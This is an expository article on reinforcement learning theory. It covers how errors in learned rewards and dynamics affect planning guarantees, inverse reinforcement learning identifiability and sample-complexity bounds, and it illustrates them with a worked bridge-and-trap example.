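# Learned rewards in model-based reinforcement learning: which guarantees survive

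## What changes when a planning agent has to infer its reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how its environment responds to actions, and it plans with that model instead of trying everything out in the world. Theorists have proved guarantees that, with enough data, the agent's plan will be almost as good as the best one available. Most of these proofs assume that the agent knows its reward function from the start or observes a reward after each action, but in many applications it does neither. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward function would even be for a household robot or for a self-driving car in a busy city. People can often demonstrate or recognise good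 behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. The agent then has to infer the reward from what people do or prefer, and it is unclear how much of the guarantees still holds.

### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition model, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. Nothing that happened earlier affects these probabilities, which is what "Markov" refers to. The reward function attaches a number to each state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, where a reward t steps ahead counts only gᵗ as much as a reward now:

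V = E[r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …]

The discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum Rmax, no value can exceed Rmax/(1−g), which is 10 for g = 0.9 and Rmax = 1. The rough planning horizon is also 1/(1−g), so an agent with g = 0.9 effectively looks about ten steps ahead. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate discounting with a navigation task where the reward is 1 on reaching a goal and 0 before that. With g = 0.9, a goal five steps away is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the best policy is to take the shortest path.

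Regret is the true value that an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. Over many episodes, regret is the sum of these losses.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and makes a single choice, so discounting plays no part. The road leads to A, where the reward is 0.6. The bridge leads with probability p = 0.9 to B, where the reward is 1, and otherwise to a trap, a state with reward 0 from which the agent can never recover the lost value. The bridge's expected reward is therefore 0.9·1 + 0.1·0 = 0.9. An expert who knows these numbers crosses the bridge, because it is worth 0.3 more than the road. An agent that takes the road has a regret of 0.3, which adds up to 30 if it repeats the mistake over 100 fresh starts.

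### Collecting data, fitting a model, planning

An agent that does not know p has to estimate it. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) gave the first algorithm that provably does this for general MDPs with a finite and reasonably small amount of experience. For every state it visits, the algorithm records the average payoff and how often each action has led to each next state. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there. After a fixed number of visits, the state counts as "known" because the recorded values are by then close to the true averages and probabilities.

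The agent then computes two plans on the known part of the environment, one to earn high return within the known states and one to leave them as quickly as possible. Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of these plans must work. If the best policy earns its return inside the known states, the agent can find a policy that does about as well. If it does not, the best policy must often leave the known states, so the agent can find a way out too. Each exit adds to the tally of some unfamiliar state, and because the number of states is finite, exploration eventually ends. The number of actions needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, the horizon and the required accuracy.

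The algorithm can use an imperfect model because small errors in the model lead to only small errors in value. Kearns and Singh called their version of this result the simulation lemma.

### The two-error guarantee

The modern form of the lemma treats errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics separately. Suppose that, at every state and action, the learned reward is within e of the true reward and the learned next-state probabilities are within d of the true ones in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the bridge example, a learned crossing probability of 0.89 instead of 0.9 is a total variation error of 0.01.

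Now fix any policy. Let V(s) be its true value from state s, and W(s) its value in the learned model. Both obey the same rule: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus g times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards differ by at most e. The learned model also averages the next state's value with slightly wrong probabilities, and because true values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1−g), this costs at most g·d·Rmax/(1−g). From the next state onwards the same errors recur, discounted by g. If Δ is the largest gap between V(s) and W(s) at any state, then

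Δ ≤ e + g·d·Rmax/(1−g) + g·Δ

and collecting the Δ terms gives

Δ ≤ e/(1−g) + g·d·Rmax/(1−g)².

This bounds how much the agent can misjudge a single policy. A planner compares many policies and picks the one that looks best in the model. It may overrate that policy by up to Δ and underrate the truly best one by up to Δ, so its regret is at most 2Δ.

If g = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and e = d = 0.01, the reward term is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the dynamics term is 0.9·0.01/0.01 = 0.9. The agent therefore misjudges the value of any policy by at most 1.0. Errors of one per cent can lead to a regret of up to 2.0, which is a fifth of the maximum value of 10.

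Errors in the dynamics account for nine tenths of the bound. A wrong reward affects the agent only when it collects that reward, but a wrong transition can put it in the wrong place for the rest of the horizon, which is why 1−g is squared in the dynamics term. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for this effect. The margin by which a learned model can reverse the true order of two policies scales as 100·d at g = 0.9 and as 10,000·d at g = 0.99.

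Some of this pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument charges for a fresh dynamics error at every step, even after the real and the modelled agent have drifted so far apart that there is no probability left to misplace. They derived the exact worst case, which for Rmax = 1 is

Δ ≤ 1/(1−g) − (1−e)/(1−g·(1−d)).

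With the numbers above, this gives about 0.917 instead of 1.0. No better bound is possible, because a simple environment attains it. The real agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, while in the learned model that state has reward 0.99 and the agent moves with probability 0.01 at each step to a state with reward 0. The correction matters more at longer horizons. For g = 0.99 and the same errors, the usual bound is 100, the entire range of possible values, and the exact bound is about 50. Even then, the regret bound is vacuous because it is twice the exact bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from what the model learns to predict well, since sharper analysis can add little.

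Other assumptions about the dynamics change the dynamics term but not the reward term. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats deterministic environments in which nearby states and actions lead to nearby next states. The learned reward again contributes e/(1−g) to the bound. The dynamics term now depends on how strongly the environment and the policy amplify small differences between states, and the bound holds only if discounting shrinks those differences faster than they grow.

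We can check the guarantee by hand in the bridge example. Suppose the agent knows that the road leads to A and is unsure only about the three rewards and p. It underrates the bridge by at most e + d and overrates the road by at most e, so it still crosses if 2e + d is below the expert's margin of 0.3. With e = d = 0.01, 2e + d is 0.03 and the regret is zero. The general bound covers the worst environment, so the actual loss can be much smaller when the best action is clearly better than the rest.

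### Observed rewards are cheap

The guarantee needs both e and d. When the agent observes its rewards, getting e takes almost no extra data. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that "learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier to efficient RL". They reason that an agent must already visit every state and action that matters many times to learn the dynamics, and it can record the rewards on the same visits. Kearns and Singh had already used this fact by setting a single visit count that makes both the reward and dynamics estimates accurate.

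A rough count shows how lopsided the two tasks are. The reward at one state and action is a single number, so an average over m noisy readings has an error of order √(1/m). The next-state distribution consists of as many numbers as there are states, S, and its error shrinks only as √(S/m). The same accuracy therefore takes about S times as many visits for the dynamics, and the guarantee is also less forgiving of dynamics errors: at g = 0.9 and Rmax = 1 it multiplies e by 10 and d by 90. If the reward has no noise, one visit settles it. Agarwal and colleagues go a step further and treat the reward as deterministic throughout their chapter on sample complexity, on the ground that much of the difficulty lies in the transition model. In their simplest method the agent samples every state and action equally often, fits the transition model by counting and plans in the result. A total of about

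g·S²·A/((1−g)⁴·ε²)

samples, times a logarithmic factor, puts the value of every policy within ε of the truth and keeps the planner's regret below 2ε, where A is the number of actions.

Jin and colleagues separated the two tasks completely. Their agent first explores without any reward. It learns policies that reach every state it can reach with reasonable probability, uses them to gather data, and fits the transition model to that data. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the agent plans for it without collecting more data. The same data work for any number of reward functions, even ones that an adversary picks after seeing the data. The agent needs about S times as many episodes as it would for one reward fixed in advance, and Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this.

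This is half of a solution for an agent that has to infer its reward. The agent can first learn the dynamics well enough for whatever reward it later settles on, which keeps d under control. But the planning phase begins when someone supplies the reward function, which this agent still has to infer.

### Inferred rewards come without an error bar

Two kinds of data can stand in for the missing reward function. One is demonstrations, which are records of an expert acting in the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from these records. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) defines an IRL problem as an MDP without its reward function, together with the expert's policy. A behavioural model links the reward to the policy through an assumed rule for how the expert's reward produces the expert's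 behaviour. In the simplest model, the expert always acts optimally.

A preference is a judgement that one course of events is better than another. The most common behavioural model for preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability

1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards along the two trajectories. A person with the rewards of the bridge example would prefer a trip that ends at B to a trip that ends at A about 60 per cent of the time, and to a trip that ends in the trap about 73 per cent of the time. The learner chooses the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

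Kaufmann and colleagues see several advantages in preferences over demonstrations. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, a learner that relies on them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons are easier to give. However, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) observes that anyone who has the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, so preferences arguably contain less information than rewards.

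With either kind of data, the learner never sees a sample of the true reward. Suppose an agent watches the expert cross the bridge 1,000 times. It sees roughly 900 arrivals at B and 100 falls into the trap, and its estimate of p has a standard error of about 0.01. More crossings would shrink d further. If the agent also observed rewards, it would by now have read off 1 at B and 0 in the trap hundreds of times. From the expert's choices alone, under the assumption that the expert is optimal, it learns only that

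0.9·r(B) + 0.1·r(trap) ≥ r(A).

After a million crossings, the learner still has the same inequality, with a more precise estimate of the 0.9. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, and Zhao and colleagues note that this reward fits every expert in every environment. They therefore have the learner recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

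Preferences can quantify differences between rewards, but only through the behavioural model and only for trajectories like those that people compared. If nobody has judged a trip that ends in the trap, the data don't determine that trip's reward, and a good fit to the recorded comparisons is no evidence about it. The simulation lemma needs e to hold at every state and action because the planner can reach any of them. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner fits its reward to predict comparisons but then uses it to train a policy, and that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

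An assumption about the reward's form can still give a uniform e. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of known features. If no feature vector is longer than B, an error of size x in the weights changes the reward by at most B·x anywhere, and the value of any policy by at most B·x/(1−g). Because the same few weights determine the reward of every trip, comparisons of some trips also constrain the reward of trips that weren't compared. In the bridge example, this helps only if the trap shares features with A or B. If the true reward is not linear in the chosen features, the bound no longer applies, and the learner has no observed rewards to check the assumption against.

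The other option is to require less than a uniform e. Zhao and colleagues show that an agent can plan safely with a learned reward if that reward never exceeds the true one and if the two assign nearly the same value to just one near-optimal policy. If they agree to within ε on an optimal policy, the planner's chosen policy has regret of at most ε, because its true value is at least its learned value, which is at least the learned value of the optimal policy. Large errors are therefore harmless if they only make options that the optimal policy doesn't use look worse than they are. For example, an agent that puts A at 0.1, B at 0.95 and the trap at 0 underestimates A by 0.5, but it values the bridge at 0.855 against a true 0.9, so it still crosses.

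That requirement is much weaker, but it still compares the learned reward with the true one. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues meets it for every reward in the feasible set, meaning every reward that would explain the expert's behavior. It produces an estimate of each that is close enough and never too high, but it cannot tell which one is the expert's own.

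## How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

Suppose the learner has the exact transition model and unlimited demonstrations from the expert. It can then determine how often the expert takes each action in every state the expert visits. If this information does not identify the reward, more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. It is enough to check one action at a time, because if no single change of action improves a policy, no other policy beats it. Let V(s) be the value of the expert's policy from state s. The policy is optimal if, for every state s and every action a,

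r(s, expert's action) + g·E[V(next state) | expert's action] ≥ r(s, a) + g·E[V(next state) | a].

Ng and Russell started with rewards that depend only on the state. When the expert's action is compared with any other action in the same state, r(s) is the same for both and cancels. The expert's action therefore only has to lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those the other action leads to.

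V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality in them. These inequalities define the feasible reward set. If two rewards are in the set, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either. Any constant reward c, including zero, is always in the set, as Choi and Kim note in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). With a constant reward, both sides of every inequality equal c/(1−g).

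The bridge example gives only one inequality, 0.9·r(B) + 0.1·r(trap) ≥ r(A). If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, exactly half of the possible combinations satisfy it, since replacing every reward x by 1−x reverses the inequality. Observing an optimal expert who always crosses therefore eliminates only half of the candidates.

Ng and Russell saw this degeneracy as a key issue and proposed choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. For rewards between 0 and 1, setting B = 1, trap = 1 and A = 0 gives the largest possible gap between bridge and road. This reward explains the expert's choice perfectly and makes the trap as good as B. The learner has only seen the expert accept the risk of the trap, so the data contain no evidence against this reward.

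An expert's behaviour also limits what the rewards can be in places the expert never goes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that these rewards can vary greatly but cannot be so high that the expert should have gone there.

### Three models of the expert

The zero reward fits because an optimal expert may break ties in any way. If both routes are worth nothing, always taking the bridge is optimal. Skalse and colleagues also consider an expert who takes every optimal action with positive probability. If such an expert never takes the road, the road must be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward. The learner still can't tell whether the road is worse by 0.3 or by 0.003.

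An expert who makes mistakes reveals more. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a model in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Let Q*(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a with probability

π(a|s) proportional to exp(β·Q*(s,a)).

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the expert chooses the best action. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best action. In the bridge example, the probability of crossing is 1/(1 + exp(−0.3·β)), which is about 57 per cent for β = 1 and 95 per cent for β = 10.

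The third standard model is maximum causal entropy. Here the expert maximises the expected sum of rewards plus a bonus of −(1/β)·log π(a|s) for each action, so it gains something from being unpredictable. Its policy is proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)), where Q now satisfies

Q(s,a) = E[r + g·(1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(s′,a′))].

The sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses as if all its later actions will be optimal, whereas a maximum causal entropy expert accounts for the randomness in its later actions. The two models give the same probabilities when there is only one choice to make, as at the fork.

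Under both models, a constant reward would make the expert choose at random, so it no longer explains every behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point to counter the common impression that rewards are always unidentifiable. The learner can also calculate the gap between the routes. If the expert crosses 57.4 per cent of the time and β = 1, the gap is log(0.574/0.426), or about 0.3. This calculation requires the right model and β, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no simple model fully captures how people choose.

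### What unlimited noisy behaviour leaves open

We can work out exactly what a Boltzmann-rational expert leaves open. In each state, the most frequent action is the best one, so its Q* equals the optimal value V*(s). Comparing the other actions with it gives

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = (1/β)·log(π(a|s)/max π(·|s)),

and the learner can observe everything on the right. Q*(s,a) is also the expected immediate reward, which we can write as r̄(s,a), plus g·E[V*(s′)]. Putting the two together,

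r̄(s,a) = (1/β)·log(π(a|s)/max π(·|s)) + V*(s) − g·E[V*(s′)].

Behaviour does not restrict V*. The learner can choose any number for each state, and the formula returns a reward function that has those optimal values and produces exactly the observed policy. With S states and A actions, r̄ consists of S·A numbers, and behaviour leaves S degrees of freedom in them. The derivation for a maximum causal entropy expert is almost the same, but uses log π(a|s) instead of the logarithm of the ratio.

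These solutions differ by potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds g·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. Along a trajectory, the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

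Because r̄ is an average over next states, behaviour also cannot reveal changes made by S′-redistribution, which raises the reward of one outcome and lowers that of another while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under either noisy model, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if potential shaping and S′-redistribution turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier work missed part of this structure because it let the reward depend only on the state, or only on the state and action. If we wrote down a single reward of 0.9 for taking the bridge, for example, we could not express how bad the trap is.

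All of the following rewards fit the expert at the fork equally well:

| Reward function | A | B | Trap | Bridge, expected | Lead over road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| S′-redistribution | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| S′-redistribution, trap above B | 0.6 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Potential shaping (0.1 at the fork) | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

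In the second row, the trap is exactly as good as B. The expert's crossing probability depends only on the lead of 0.3, so it is the same in every row, and we can't distinguish the rows however many demonstrations we observe.

The learner doesn't need to tell these rewards apart to plan in the same environment. S′-redistribution leaves the value of every policy unchanged, and potential shaping shifts the values of all policies by the same amount from a given start. The learner can therefore compute the true regret of any policy from any of these rewards. It can also outperform the expert it learned from. At β = 1 the expert averages about 0.77 per trip because it often takes the road, while a learner that plans with any row of the table always crosses and earns 0.9.

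This depends on the dynamics staying the same. If the chance of falling into the trap rose to 0.2, the true lead would shrink to 0.2, but the second row of the table would still give 0.3. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for entropy-regularised experts, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can remove all the ambiguity except a constant.

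### Planning with the mean reward

When the expert is optimal, or when demonstrations are few, the rewards still consistent with the demonstrations can have different optimal policies. The learner may also be unable to copy the expert, for example if it has too little fuel for the expert's route. It then has to decide which reward to plan with.

The Bayesian answer starts from a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before the learner sees any data. Multiplying it by the probability of the demonstrations under each reward, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. Let n(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. It depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. The value of the policy is the sum of n(s,a)·r(s,a) over all states and actions, so its average over the posterior is

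E[V(r)] = E[Σ n(s,a)·r(s,a)]

= Σ n(s,a)·E[r(s,a)] = V(E[r]).

The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved this and used it to replace a search over policies and rewards with a single planning problem. The same policy also minimises expected regret, because the planner's choice doesn't affect how well the best policy for each reward would do. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the result in this form. The proof requires known dynamics. If the dynamics were also uncertain, n(s,a) would vary along with r(s,a), and the average of their product need not equal the product of their averages.

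If each of the three rewards in the bridge example has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and an optimal expert crosses, the posterior means are about 0.32 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.52 for the trap. The bridge is worth about 0.64 under these rewards, so the planner crosses. But the mean reward for the trap is higher than for A. It stays close to its prior mean of 0.5 because the trap's reward has little weight in the expert's decision.

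Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean reward can contradict the behaviour it was inferred from. In their example, five states lie in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. The agent can advance, which takes it right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, or return to the left end. With g = 0.9 the best policy always advances, and the demonstrations show the expert advancing from every state. Yet even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses "return" at the left end. With a uniform prior, it also does so in the next state. Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward instead. In grid worlds with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each and the correct prior on rewards, it lost less value than the mean in all four settings where they report both, by between 0.09 and 2.05.

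This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees the best result on average over the posterior, not for every true reward. Choi and Kim's expert was optimal, but their posterior came from the Boltzmann model, so it still gave weight to rewards under which the expert had made mistakes. If the learner knows that the expert is optimal, the problem goes away, because the posterior then covers only the feasible set, and the average of feasible rewards is also feasible.

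### A neutral prior

The mean reward is only as good as the prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that even a uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies. If we draw rewards from this prior, some policies are optimal more often than others. The learner would thus start out biased towards those policies before seeing anything the expert does.

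They instead put bounds on the optimal values and on how much each action loses compared with the best one. For the optimal model, they adjust the bounds so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of the rewards. For the noisy models, every policy that gives each action at least some minimum probability gets an equal share. The learner then plans with the centroid, the average of all the rewards within these bounds that fit the expert's behaviour.

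The centroid has a simple form because the bounds on V* are symmetric around zero, so the terms containing V* in the formula for r̄ average out and leave only the part that behaviour determines. Up to scaling, the centroid is log(π(a|s)/max π(·|s)) for a Boltzmann-rational expert and log π(a|s) for a maximum causal entropy expert. For an optimal expert, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visits. At the fork, the Boltzmann centroid for β = 1 is 0 for the bridge and −0.3 for the road.

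Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the behavioural model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward. The learner can also estimate the centroid directly from demonstrations, without sampling rewards from a posterior. But the centroid mostly rewards repeating what the expert did. If the expert is optimal, the centroid gives crossing the bridge a reward of 1 whether it ends at B or in the trap. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior, which changes with the environment, as a mathematical device to compromise between arbitrary and worst-case choice, and they don't claim that the expert's reward comes from it.

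### Preparing for the worst

A learner can avoid relying on a prior by choosing the policy whose largest possible regret, over all feasible rewards, is smallest. This can lead to a different decision from planning with the mean reward. Suppose that, after a few demonstrations from a noisy expert, the rewards at A and B are known, and the trap's reward is 0 with 95 per cent probability and −20 with 5 per cent probability. The trap's mean reward is −1, so the bridge is worth 0.8 on average and a planner using the mean crosses it. If the trap's reward is −20, however, the bridge is worth −1.1 and crossing has a regret of 1.7. Taking the road has a regret of at most 0.3, so the worst-case planner takes the road.

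*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows choices in between, such as conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst part of the posterior. Here a learner averaging over the worst fifth would take the road, and one averaging over the worst half would cross.

Choosing a policy by its worst-case regret still requires a limit on the size of rewards. The feasible set is unbounded, so without a limit the possible regret of any policy would be infinite, and different limits can lead to different choices. Finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also computationally hard in general.

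The problem becomes tractable when narrowed to how much better one policy is than another. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) find the smallest and largest differences in value across all feasible rewards and use the midpoint as the estimate, so the error is at most half the range. They call the smallest achievable worst-case error the "uninformativeness" of the data for that question.

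In one simulation, a person named Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of objects on a road. The learner uses six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible rewards give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner picks the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by as much as 0.82. An answer based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the learner can tell that the feedback does not settle which policy Alice prefers.

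At the fork, how much behaviour reveals depends heavily on which options we compare. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal expert's behaviour shows only that the bridge's lead over the road is between 0 and 1. The midpoint estimate of 0.5 can be off by as much as 0.5. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β reveals that the lead is exactly 0.3. But a learner observing that expert can only narrow the trap's lead over A to between −0.6 and 1. The robust estimate is that the trap is better by 0.2, when it is actually worse by 0.6.

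## How much data is needed when the dynamics are unknown too?

The previous section assumed that the learner had the exact transition model and unlimited demonstrations. Without them, it needs two kinds of data. Expert demonstrations show which actions the expert takes and where they lead. Samples that the learner can collect by acting in the environment also show where other actions lead. The feasible reward set depends on both, because the expert's action is optimal only if no alternative has a higher expected return.

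At the fork, a single demonstration shows that a deterministic expert takes the bridge. A thousand more would improve the estimate of p, but they would not show where the road leads. In longer tasks, the learner also has to see the expert in every state the expert visits. If it mattered what the expert does after falling into the trap, the learner would need 29 crossings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, derive this count in general. If the expert's rarest state comes up in a fraction q of the demonstrations, the learner needs about

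log(1/δ)/log(1/(1−q))

demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, to have seen all of the expert's states with probability 1−δ. The accuracy ε does not appear in this formula, because one look at a deterministic expert settles what the expert does in that state. An expert who alternates between equally good actions takes longer to observe. An action that the expert chooses with probability 0.01, for example, takes about 100 visits to show up.

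The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from environment samples, and halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The results below concern small finite problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Rewards are not discounted, so H takes the place of 1/(1−g). They can differ from step to step and lie between −1 and 1 unless stated otherwise. The expert is optimal, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible-set approach to suboptimal demonstrators.

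### Sampling every action equally often

The easiest case is when the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) analyses the simplest method for this case. In each round, the learner queries every combination of state, action and step once. The simulator returns a next state, drawn from the true probabilities, and the action the expert would take. The learner records the expert's actions and estimates the probability of each next state as the fraction of that combination's samples that ended there. It also computes an error margin for each combination, which is proportional to the number of steps remaining and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The learner stops when every margin is below ε.

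It then puts its estimates into an explicit formula for the feasible reward set:

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(next state)] − L(s,a).

V can be any function of the state and the step. L is zero for the expert's actions and any non-negative number for all others. Every choice of V and L gives a reward that makes the expert optimal, with V as the optimal value and L as the loss from taking action a instead of the expert's action. Conversely, every feasible reward has this form. The formula for the noisy experts in the previous section was almost the same, but their behaviour determined the loss, so only V could vary, whereas with an optimal expert both can vary.

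### How errors move the boundary

The transition probabilities enter the formula through E[V(next state)], so an error in them shifts the boundary of the feasible set. Suppose the learner at the fork estimates p as 0.89. It then believes that the expert's choice implies

0.89·r(B) + 0.11·r(trap) ≥ r(A).

A reward of 1 at B, 0 in the trap and 0.9 at A makes both routes worth 0.9, so crossing is optimal and the reward is feasible. The learner rejects this reward because it values the bridge at only 0.89. The nearest reward that it accepts has A lower by 0.009 and the trap higher by 0.009. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reward in either set, true or learned, is further than this from the other set. This largest gap is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step.

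Metelli and colleagues proved a general limit on how far the set can move. For each state and action with k steps remaining, including the current one, compute

k·(2d + m),

where d is the total variation error in the next-state probabilities, and m is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise. If ρ is the largest of these numbers, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1+ρ). With ten steps and d = 0.01, ρ is 0.2 and the set moves by at most 0.33. If the learner also misses one of the expert's actions at the first step, ρ is at least 10 and the limit rises to at least 1.8, when no two rewards can differ by more than 2. The learner therefore has to get the list of expert actions exactly right, but it does not need to know how often the expert takes each one.

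This smooth behaviour can disappear when the learner restricts the form of the reward. In one counterexample, the reward depends only on the state. The expert's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one, while the alternative action leads to each with equal probability. If the learner estimates the first probability as slightly below one half, the expert seems to prefer the bad state. Only rewards that rank the bad state at least as high as the good one can explain this, and the nearest of them is at least 1 away from the true reward, however small the estimation error. The fork example avoids this problem because the road leads to its own destination. Requiring the expert's action to be better by a minimum margin is also fragile, since a small error can leave no feasible rewards.

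### The number of samples

Suppose the learner wants a Hausdorff distance of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. Metelli and colleagues showed that, on some problems, every method needs on the order of

H³·S·A/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

simulator queries, even if it already knows the expert's policy. Uniform sampling needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors.

For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 40,000 and the bracket is about 13. This gives about 520,000 queries, or 1,300 for each of the 400 combinations of state, action and step. This figure only indicates the order of magnitude, because it leaves out constants and the lower bound formally requires H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32. With the constants from the two proofs, the lower bound would be about 140 queries and the upper bound about 27 million.

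The formula is more useful for showing what makes the problem harder. Doubling the number of states raises the count from 520,000 to about 1.8 million, and halving ε instead raises it to 2.1 million. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, which cuts the original count to 52,000.

The number of states, S, appears twice in the formula because there are S states to sample from and each action can lead to any of S next states. The second factor comes from hard problems in which the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability. Every other action makes some of those states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S. To plan for a single reward, the learner would need only the average value of the next state, which is one number per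 action. But the feasible set contains rewards sensitive to each of these patterns, so the learner has to identify the pattern itself.

An error of 1 in the reward is also very large, because it can make the learner misjudge a policy by 1 at each of the ten steps. The learner's regret could then be as high as 20, the entire range of possible values. To guarantee a regret of at most 1 by this argument, the learner would need ε = 0.05 and about 208 million queries.

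### One model for every reward

Regret can be small even if some rewards are inaccurate, because some states are almost impossible to reach. Reward-free exploration, introduced in the first section, uses this fact. Here ε is the largest regret allowed for any later reward.

Jin and colleagues use ordinary reinforcement learning to explore. For each state and step, their agent defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm then finds policies that are good at getting there. The agent modifies these policies to choose a random action on arrival, so that it tries all the actions. Finally, it draws policies at random from the whole collection, follows them and records the transitions.

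The agent can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step with probability above ε/(2·S·H²), which is 0.0005 in the worked example. There are at most S·H such state-step pairs, and reaching one can change the total reward by at most H if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring all of them therefore changes the value of any policy by at most ε/2.

This algorithm needs on the order of H⁵·S²·A/ε² episodes, while Jin and colleagues proved only that H²·S²·A/ε² are necessary. For the numbers above, the gap is between 40 million and 40,000 episodes. Later work closed this gap. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) introduced RF-Express, an algorithm that needs about H³·S·A/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S) episodes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that no method can do better, up to logarithmic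 factors.

This is the same formula as for uniform sampling, and it again gives 520,000, but the number is now in episodes of ten steps, and ε limits the regret instead of the error in the reward. A regret of at most 1 therefore takes 5.2 million steps, compared with the 208 million queries above. The exact ratio isn't meaningful without the constants, but bounding the regret through the reward error does add a factor of H.

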